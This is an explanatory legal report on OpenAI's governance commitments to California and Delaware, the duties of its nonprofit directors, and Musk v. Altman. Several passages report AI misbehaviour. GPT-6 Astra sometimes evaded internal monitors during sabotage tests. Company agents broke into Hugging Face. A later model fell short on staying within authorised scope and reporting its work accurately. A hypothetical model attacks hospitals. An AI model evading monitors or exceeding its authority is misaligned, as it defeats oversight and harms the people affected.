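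Clause 8's rule about ignoring stockholders is part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, so a PBC director who put profit first would be breaking the company's own rules. The Foundation, as a stockholder, would be the obvious plaintiff, but most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be suing themselves. The attorney general would probably have to argue that the Foundation breached its duty to the mission by failing to act.

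OpenAI might also argue that it never promised some of these things, but this argument looks weak. The memorandum lists them as "Representations", a term lawyers often use for statements of fact as distinct from promises about the future. On this reading, OpenAI truthfully described its plans in October 2025 and was free to change them later. But the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the list, and most of the clauses set out what OpenAI "will" or "shall" do.

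Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum, although many clauses describe what the PBC will do. To enforce those clauses, the attorney general would sue the Foundation and ask the judge to make it use its control over the PBC. Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract if the parties meant to benefit them, but clause 23 limits the terms to the parties. An advocacy group that thinks OpenAI has broken the memorandum can do little more than write to the attorney general.

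Under clause 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Damages would help little, since a missed meeting costs California almost nothing. The attorney general would more likely seek specific performance, an order that compels a party to do what it promised. Judges grant these orders only if the promise is clear enough to enforce. A 21-day notice period is clear enough, but "measures to mitigate risks" probably is not. If OpenAI disobeyed an order, the judge could punish it for contempt of court, so the lack of a stated penalty matters less once the attorney general has won an order.

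The same facts could also support a claim outside the memorandum, under charity law or the UCL. The attorney general reserves all rights in clause 28, and under clause 23 the memorandum does not settle anyone's rights in other litigation.

The attorney general's main concession was a promise not to object to the recapitalization. Under clause 22, that promise depends, among other things, on OpenAI having left out no facts material to the review. If OpenAI left any out, the attorney general could still object. But unwinding the recapitalization would now be very disruptive, because investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in a round that closed in March 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* (2026). A judge would be reluctant to order it, and an attorney general would probably use the threat to bargain for new conditions.

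Neither side can walk away. Under clause 27 the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and it has no expiry date.

### If the Foundation gives up its Class N shares

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N shares carry the right to appoint the PBC's directors. Clause 2 guarantees the Foundation's control only while it holds these shares, and lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give them up.

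If the board gave up the Class N shares, the Foundation could no longer appoint or remove the PBC's directors. It would also lose its clause 7 veto over changes to the PBC's mission and the sale of the company. The SSC's powers do not formally depend on the shares, but the committee would then belong to a charity that no longer controlled the company, and would have to rely on its contract with the PBC. Under clause 13, no one may end a separate contract that gives the Foundation access to the PBC's staff and technology without the Foundation's written consent. The memorandum gives the SSC's contract no equivalent protection.

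The attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice, because giving up the shares looks like a change of control. During that time she could ask a court to block it under charity law. If the Foundation received nothing in return, she would have a strong case, because the board could hardly claim to be loyal to the mission while giving away something so valuable. Obsolete reported that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who opposed the recapitalization, thinks control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the PBC, or $100 billion to $200 billion at the October 2025 valuation.

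A sale at a fair price would be harder to stop. The Foundation could say it was following the example of Blue Cross of California, and the attorney general could cite Queen of Angels in response. She would have to argue that the mission requires the Foundation to keep control over how OpenAI develops AI, and that spending the proceeds on good causes is no substitute. That would be difficult to argue because the mission is so broad.

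### Critics and supporters

OpenAI defended the deal by arguing that safety and money go together. Its lawyers had told Bonta that many potential investors had turned it down because of the old structure, and that companies with no charitable mission would develop the technology first if OpenAI fell behind. After the deal, its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources". Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago, had disputed the financial argument because he thought that capping investors' returns at 100 times their original investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money.

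The attorneys general described the deal as a safety measure. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's adherence to its mission, and Jennings said the commitments made safety and security the organisations' first priority. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said he expected the SSC to play a "pretty active role" but wanted to see who would sit on it and how close they were to the company.

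Some of OpenAI's critics also saw gains. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped to organise letters against the restructuring, called clause 8 and the power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete. Hedley's main objection was that the Foundation and the PBC had almost identical boards. At the time of the deal, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so they would have had to dismiss themselves to replace that board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

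The memorandum only partly deals with these conflicts. The PBC needs a majority of independent directors, but under clause 15 the PBC's own board decides who is independent. According to research by watchdog groups, cited by Obsolete, Taylor and two other directors ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its success. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to the mission, and the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

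Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He argued that the overlap mattered less because the Foundation's directors still owe a fiduciary duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. He was right about the law, but in practice an attorney general would need to know how the directors had reached a decision, and the directors would be the best source of that information.

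In May 2026 a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the deal. The coalition, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), cited evidence from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and said the company might have withheld important facts from Bonta. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. According to The Sacramento Bee (2026), the coalition sent a second letter that month asking Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details of its contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, from his office.

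The Cerebras contract could matter because of the condition in clause 22. The contract was worth $20 billion, and Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, according to the coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). But OpenAI signed it about two months after the memorandum, so Bonta would have to show that OpenAI already knew in October that the deal was likely, and that this information would have affected his review.

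The *Report Card* reviewed OpenAI's first year under the memorandum. The coalition accepted that OpenAI had met the deadline in clause 14 when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. The clause requires a "current" director of the nonprofit to serve only on its board. Read literally, "current" might have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's version just requires two directors who serve only on that board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies it. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

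Some of the coalition's complaints go beyond the memorandum's text. The coalition faulted OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission-statement language, but clause 3 refers to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and changing a mission statement elsewhere would not breach it. The coalition also wrote that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly, but no clause does so directly. The Foundation has to ask the PBC for staff and resources under clause 13, which entitles it to any that it reasonably needs for its mission and gives its board the final decision in a disagreement.

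### The agreements since October 2025

Neither attorney general appears to have invoked the agreements so far, although both have had requests and occasions to do so. OpenAI itself wrote to both offices in April 2026 asking them to investigate Musk's efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

The best occasion to invoke the memorandum was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), does not mention the memorandum. In November he sued the Foundation and the PBC in the San Francisco court that clause 24 names, but his two claims are for unfair competition and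 public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK.

Bonta had practical reasons to choose those laws. The memorandum sets no standard for how OpenAI must test its models, and it lacks the penalties that a UCL claim offers. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI may also have broken its promise in clause 18 to provide timely information. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and will keep working with the attorney general's office.

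Investors cannot yet read how OpenAI describes these obligations. The company announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. The statement, including its section on risks, remains private. OpenAI must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027. Ten other state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine the filings closely because Altman has personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

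Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, who negotiated the state's commitments, will still be in charge of them when a listing becomes possible. She won a third four-year term on 3 November 2026 (WHYY, *Kathy Jennings wins third term as Delaware attorney general*), and it begins in January 2027. The California memorandum stays in force when an attorney general leaves office, but a successor who thought it a burden on the industry could agree with OpenAI to end it, or never enforce it.

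## What OpenAI's nonprofit board can do about safety, and what it has done

Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's directors judge whether a model is safe enough to release. An attorney general who disagrees with them usually has to show that they broke a duty under Delaware law, and Delaware's judges defer heavily to directors' decisions.

### Care and the business judgment rule

Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of a corporation's affairs, and judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, according to *The Delaware Way* on the state's Delaware Corporate Law website. Under this deference, known as the business judgment rule, the judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. Unless the plaintiff can rebut that presumption, the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise.

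The law sets a higher standard for directors than judges will enforce. OpenCasebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reprints part of a 2013 opinion about a company called Trados. The opinion separates the standard of conduct (how directors should behave) from the standard of review (how closely a judge checks). Directors should take reasonable care, but a plaintiff who wants damages must generally prove gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found a board grossly negligent for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing a valuation study or reading the merger agreement.

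Delaware's legislature reacted to that decision by letting corporations excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) discusses this protection, called exculpation. It doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, and a judge can still grant an injunction. Exculpation may therefore matter little to an attorney general who wants to change how a charity behaves, not collect money from its directors.

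### Loyalty to the mission

The leading Delaware case on charity directors grew out of a quarrel among four siblings who ran the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity that held most of its wealth in Alleghany shares. All four also personally held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and one of them, Fred Kirby, was both president of the charity and chairman of Alleghany. In 1985, with a tax deadline approaching, the charity swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. The charity's lawyer negotiated an exchange at market prices, but he had no authority to look for other buyers, and the charity never hired a bank to assess whether the deal was fair.

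Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap under trust law, which almost forbids trustees to do business with themselves. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the looser rules of corporate law and upheld the deal. Under those rules, a charity's directors may approve a transaction in which they have a personal interest if independent directors also approve it or a judge finds it fair. The attorney general can challenge such a transaction in court.

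The judges extended the business judgment rule to charities but added that directors have "a special duty" to advance a charity's goals and protect its assets. Directors have no power to take an action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. An attorney general challenging the release of a dangerous model would probably quote the "threat" phrase first, because it covers threats to the charity's mission as well as to its assets.

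However, the judges applied their own test leniently. Fred had been the charity's only member for 11 years, although its certificate required three, and then secretly appointed his wife and four children. The judges refused to remove him because nobody had shown that the charity lost money or that he had profited. A judge would find little in *Oberly* comparable to a release that threatened the mission but cost the Foundation nothing.

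*Oberly* is more useful on conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the overlap between the Foundation's and the PBC's boards as a structural conflict. In *Oberly*, Fred's two seats created a conflict even though he had stayed away from Alleghany's vote. OpenAI could reply that clause 8 of the memorandum gives directors the same duty on safety questions in both seats. This is a good answer for a director with no money at stake, but a poor one for a director who owns shares in a company that would profit from an early launch. A judge might give extra weight to the votes of Kolter and Christiano, who have no seat on the PBC's board.

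### The duty to monitor

A board can also fail by not paying attention. Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million to settle claims over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and its shareholders sued the directors for missing the problem. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed to do this is possibly the hardest kind to win in corporate law. Under later decisions, a plaintiff must prove either that the directors set up no reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both count as disloyalty, so exculpation doesn't protect the directors.

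Few of these claims got far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. The shareholders alleged that managers had received a series of bad test results, but that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker. Blue Bell's insurers and directors later settled for a reported $60 million.

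Both decisions concerned ordinary companies, but the duty probably applies to charities too. *Oberly* directs judges to corporate law and cites a 1974 case about a nonprofit hospital in Washington. The judge held that a charity's directors must supervise its affairs and cannot leave the job to officers or committees, according to LexPlug's *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries*. He refused to award damages or remove anyone, and granted only a declaration and a limited injunction. Given its mission, OpenAI's Foundation would also find it hard to argue that the safety of AI models is a side issue.

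The bigger obstacle is that Delaware's judges have mostly used this duty to make boards watch for breaches of the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The full board had allegedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the directors had not broken any law or acted in bad faith. OpenAI's directors could raise the same defence over safety tests that no federal statute requires. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, weakens that defence because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

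### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the power to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company, investors had no vote, and the directors owed their duties to the mission. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four soon left the board.

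Safety was part of the dispute, but how large a part is unclear. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit by a ChatGPT user, quotes Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, as accusing Altman of "creating chaos". It also alleges that the board fired him over safety. But WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's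 conduct had not required his removal.

Altman returned mostly because of commercial pressure. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through.

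The directors could lawfully have held out. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. Staff found this shocking, but the judges in Queen of Angels held something close to it, that a charity's purpose comes before the survival of a profitable arrangement. The directors could also lawfully have given way, because a laboratory with no researchers can do little to make AI safe, and a judge would have treated the decision as a reasonable business judgment.

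The 2026 trial of Musk's suit could have produced a ruling on some of this, but the jury decided that Musk had sued too late and made no finding on whether anyone had breached the charitable trust. Jurors had heard hours of testimony about Altman's removal and return, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's lawyer said the testimony cast doubt on Altman's commitment to the mission.

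Legal scholars have drawn different lessons from the episode. Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who specialise in nonprofit law, treated it in *Tax Notes* in early 2024 as a question of charity law, in which the directors answer to the charity's purpose and not to the investors in its subsidiaries. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School was more doubtful. He argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that even inventive governance structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive, and that directors who are independent of investors do not automatically serve the public. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, reached a similar view from experience, writing in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

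These positions are compatible, since directors can have a duty that they are too weak to carry out. The best reply to Tallarita is that staff pressure need not always work against the board, as it did in 2023, when the staff forced the board to retreat. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition by October 2026. If the board dismissed a chief executive over an unsafe launch today, many of the researchers might support it. But they also own shares in a company that plans to go public, and they risk much less by signing a petition than by resigning.

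### Who decided on the pauses and releases of 2026

OpenAI has slowed down several times since July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also introduced new monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

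Altman announced the August pause himself, writing "We have paused some frontier RL training" in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). (RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by trial and error.) OpenAI's longer account, *Path to Astra* (2026), also uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the board nor the SSC. The published emergency procedure relies on staff. If a monitoring alert suggests a serious breach, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

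The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September was a harder decision. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company first offered the model to a limited set of organisations and reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

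OpenAI also disclosed a weakness. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. The company still considered Astra better behaved overall. Reasonable directors could have disagreed about whether to release it, but the overview doesn't record whether any directors voted.

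The SSC may well have approved Astra. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), said that the committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's, which describes its authority rather than an actual vote. The report also said that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and accurately telling users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had also paused testing and training of its most capable models. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called the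 delay "a good decision" but doubted that companies in a race could be trusted to weigh risks as the public would. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be making it.

None of these public accounts shows whether the SSC ordered, approved or merely heard about any of the decisions. OpenAI was more open in September 2024, when it said that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. He would not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

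OpenAI's rules suggest that managers usually decide on releases. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, after advice from a staff group. The SSC can demand reports and review these decisions, and the board can reverse the decisions. If the company still works this way, the most likely explanation for the pauses is that managers ordered them and told the SSC.

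Managers can properly stop their own work without the committee's permission, but their doing so wouldn't test the nonprofit's power. The committee matters most when it refuses a launch that managers want, and there is no public example of that. OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down, including an investigation by California's attorney general and a planned stock market listing.

The directors have been warned repeatedly. When Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In October three dismissed safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote to the committee that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up or work with outside experts. OpenAI denies punishing them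 for their views and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The letter matters legally whichever side is right about the dismissals. A reporting system depends on employees being willing to report, and the committee now has a written warning that some may not be. It could respond by interviewing safety staff without managers present. If it did nothing and a frightened employee later kept quiet about a dangerous test result, an attorney general would cite the letter as a warning the directors ignored.

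### A release that goes wrong

Suppose OpenAI's staff warn the SSC in a report that a new model could evade its monitors and attack hospital networks, and recommend a three-month delay. The committee reads the report, questions the staff for a day, asks for two more safeguards and approves the release. A month later, agents running on the model shut down several hospitals, and the attorney general sues the committee's members.

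The attorney general's claim for breach of the duty of care would probably fail. The committee members knew about the risk and took it seriously, and the business judgment rule protects informed decisions that turn out badly. Delaware law also lets directors rely in good faith on experts and officers, so any specialist who had called the new safeguards adequate would help the defence. She would have a stronger case if the committee had approved the launch in ten minutes and never asked why the staff wanted a delay. Even then, exculpation would probably spare the members from paying damages, and she could get only an order changing how they review models.

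On loyalty, she would argue that the release clearly threatened the mission of benefiting humanity. The members would answer that the model also helped doctors and network defenders, and that a rival would soon have released something similar with weaker safeguards. A judge would probably accept this if the members sincerely believed it. But they might have to prove that their decision was fair if an email showed that they had approved the launch to help the share price, or if a member with a large stake in a supplier had cast the deciding vote. Judges normally test fairness by looking at the price and how the parties negotiated it, so they would need to adapt the test to a decision about safety.

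The oversight claim would be weak because the reporting system worked. The attorney general would have to show that the members consciously ignored the warning, and the two extra safeguards are evidence that they didn't. She would have a much better case if the members had also learned from the report that the launch would break California's frontier AI law, because directors may take business risks but may not knowingly have a corporation break the law, even for good reasons.

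If the report never reached the committee, its members can't say that they weighed the warning, and the result depends on why they didn't see it.

If a manager hid the document from a committee that normally received such reports, the members have a good defence, because they had a reasonable system and the manager deceived them. The attorney general could still use the episode to demand changes, but one missing document doesn't show a sustained failure of oversight. The manager would be more obviously at fault, but he works for the PBC, so the Foundation would have to use its control over the company to act against him.

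If nobody had required staff to send such reports to the committee, the case would look more like Blue Bell's. The members would have overseen the Foundation's most important risk without a system for learning about it. They couldn't easily blame a lack of access, given the chair's rights under clause 10 of the memorandum. They would cite SolarWinds and argue that members of a functioning committee, however badly informed, have not acted in bad faith. The attorney general would have a fair chance of getting past a motion to dismiss. She could then demand minutes, emails and testimony, and the Foundation would have a strong reason to settle by agreeing that every serious safety warning must go to the committee before a launch.

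## Musk v. Altman and who may sue for a charity's mission

An attorney general who believes a charity has abandoned its mission may still decide not to sue because she is short of staff, doubts the evidence or prefers to negotiate. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, argued that he could sue in his own right. His federal suit against OpenAI and its leaders, filed in August 2024, became the main test of whether a private person can enforce the mission of a nonprofit that develops AI.

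### Who can sue besides the attorney general

Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's Supreme Court allowed trustees to sue as well, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians*, a case the Queen of Angels judges later relied on. Some of the college's trustees had sued to stop its change to teaching mainstream medicine. The court saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power", as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted in her January 2026 ruling in Musk's suit (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). The court worried about "harassing litigation", but mainly from the general public, since trustees are few and already responsible for looking after the charity.

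In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a director who brings such a suit while in office can continue it after losing her seat, so a hostile board could not end the case just by voting her out. The ruling would not have helped Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's return in 2023 without having sued. It might help a future director who sued over an unsafe release and was then voted off the board. OpenAI would probably argue that Delaware law governs what the directors of a Delaware charity may do.

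Donors have a weaker claim, because a gift normally ends the giver's interest in the money. In 1959 the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, expressly denied standing to the "settlor" of a charitable trust, the person who creates it. In 2005 a California appeal court nevertheless let a foundation sue UCLA over a chair in cardiothoracic surgery that it had endowed to support basic research. The foundation complained that UCLA had not hired anyone qualified. Under the terms of the gift, the money was to pass to another medical school if UCLA broke the conditions. In 2012 a new edition of the *Restatement* added settlors to its list of people who may sue.

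Anyone else needs a special interest in the charity to sue, beyond that of the general public. An elderly man with a right to a room in a charitable home might have one, but a ChatGPT user who merely belongs to "all of humanity" would not. The attorney general can also grant a private person "relator status", which is permission to bring a case that otherwise belongs to the state.

### Musk's gifts and his claims

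Gonzalez Rogers gave two figures for Musk's donations. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she described gifts of more than $44 million as undisputed. In January 2026, after the two sides exchanged evidence, she put the total at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. She didn't explain the difference. The lower figure is probably more reliable because she cited payment records for it. Most reports of the trial used that figure, although The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* used $44 million.

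Musk took two claims against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to trial. The first was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, sharing its technology publicly. In 2019 OpenAI moved its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft later invested billions in it. Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. His second claim against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman was unjust enrichment, or keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense. He had dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

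Under a trust, a donor can enforce only the terms attached to his own gift, whereas the mission in OpenAI's founding documents binds everything the nonprofit owns. Musk's two terms did not mention safety, although the founders had agreed in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Even if he had won, the court would have had no reason to order safety tests. Enforcing the open-source term might have increased the risk, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing it.

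### The 2025 ruling on an injunction

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. He had to show that he would probably win, or at least that he had raised serious questions and would suffer far more without the order than OpenAI would with it. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025.

Musk had no contract or gift agreement setting out his terms, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman told him that the planned nonprofit would be "for the good of the world", and Musk answered "Agree on all." In September 2017, while his co-founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had himself considered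 turning the nonprofit into a business. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

She was more sympathetic to Musk on everything else. She wrote that if a trust existed, the public interest and the balance of fairness would favour stopping the conversion, and spending tax-subsidised donations on it would cause irreparable harm. She offered him an early trial. However, she noted that Musk had weakened his claim of irreparable harm in February 2025 by offering $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers.

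Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School thought the judge saw a possible "serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan but wanted more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). On the Effective Altruism Forum, *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* argued that the obstacle was Musk's uncertain standing, and that the injunction would have been justified if someone with clear standing had sought it. A reply, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, questioned that reading.

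The reply was closer to what the judge wrote. In a footnote, she accepted Musk's standing as a settlor but doubted whether his gifts had created a trust. But the two questions overlap, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, because Musk could sue as the creator of a trust only if a trust existed. An attorney general could avoid this problem by relying on the nonprofit's founding documents.

### What the attorneys general did

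Musk asked Bonta to join him as a plaintiff and, when Bonta didn't respond, named him as a defendant. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and fellow plaintiff, also asked Bonta for relator status. He had not answered by the March 2025 ruling.

One of Musk and Zilis's claims failed because they lacked Attorney General Bonta's support. Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code covers transactions in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. The attorney general can sue over them, and so can the charity and its current members, directors and officers if the attorney general is joined in the case. Anyone else needs relator status from the attorney general. Musk and Zilis no longer held any of these positions, so Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim. Under the same rule, a former director who learned that colleagues had approved a risky launch to benefit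 their own investments might have to wait for the attorney general to act.

Bonta had good reasons to stay out of Musk's lawsuit. His office was already questioning OpenAI, and he could bargain for safety terms that Musk had no interest in. Joining it would also have helped Musk, who owns xAI, an OpenAI competitor. Jennings, too, kept to her own review in Delaware, and both accepted the recapitalization while Musk was still trying to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure in court.

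### Standing and the existence of a trust

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in January 2026.

On standing, the judge held that Musk could sue both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest. One weakness in her reasoning is that *Holt* made the 1959 *Restatement* part of California law, and that edition did not let settlors sue. She answered that California's courts now look to the newer edition, and cited a 2022 decision about Narcotics Anonymous that did so. This is a reasonable prediction of what the state's Supreme Court would decide, but a federal trial judge's reading of state law doesn't bind California courts.

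OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money by paying it through intermediaries. He had used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund legally hands over the money, takes a tax deduction, and then recommends grants. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because the funds had made the grants Musk recommended. She thought the opposite ruling would leave many charitable trusts with nobody to enforce them.

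She also refused to treat OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware as a bar to suing under California's charity statute. OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California, and any breach had allegedly happened there. Bonta could use the same argument if OpenAI claimed that only Delaware's rules applied.

Whether a trust existed was harder to decide. Under the *Restatement*, an outright gift to a hospital for its general purposes doesn't create a trust, but a gift to support medical research does. OpenAI said Musk's donations were of the first kind, and Musk cited the two terms he said he had attached. Gonzalez Rogers decided that a donor's terms could create a trust even if they matched what the charity was already doing. She left it for the trial to settle whether Musk had attached his two terms.

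Musk's lawyers found damaging notes in Brockman's private files. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". These notes suggest that the founders misled a donor, but they are weaker evidence that Musk had attached a legal condition to his money. He had made many of his payments before the assurances.

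### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were only advisory, so the decision was legally the judge's. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be a federal trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

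A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years. That period generally starts when the plaintiff learns of the breach or has good reason to suspect it. Musk's claim was therefore too late if that happened before 5 August 2021. The cut-off for unjust enrichment was August 2022 because that claim had a two-year limit. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 as the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added to the suit three years after that date.

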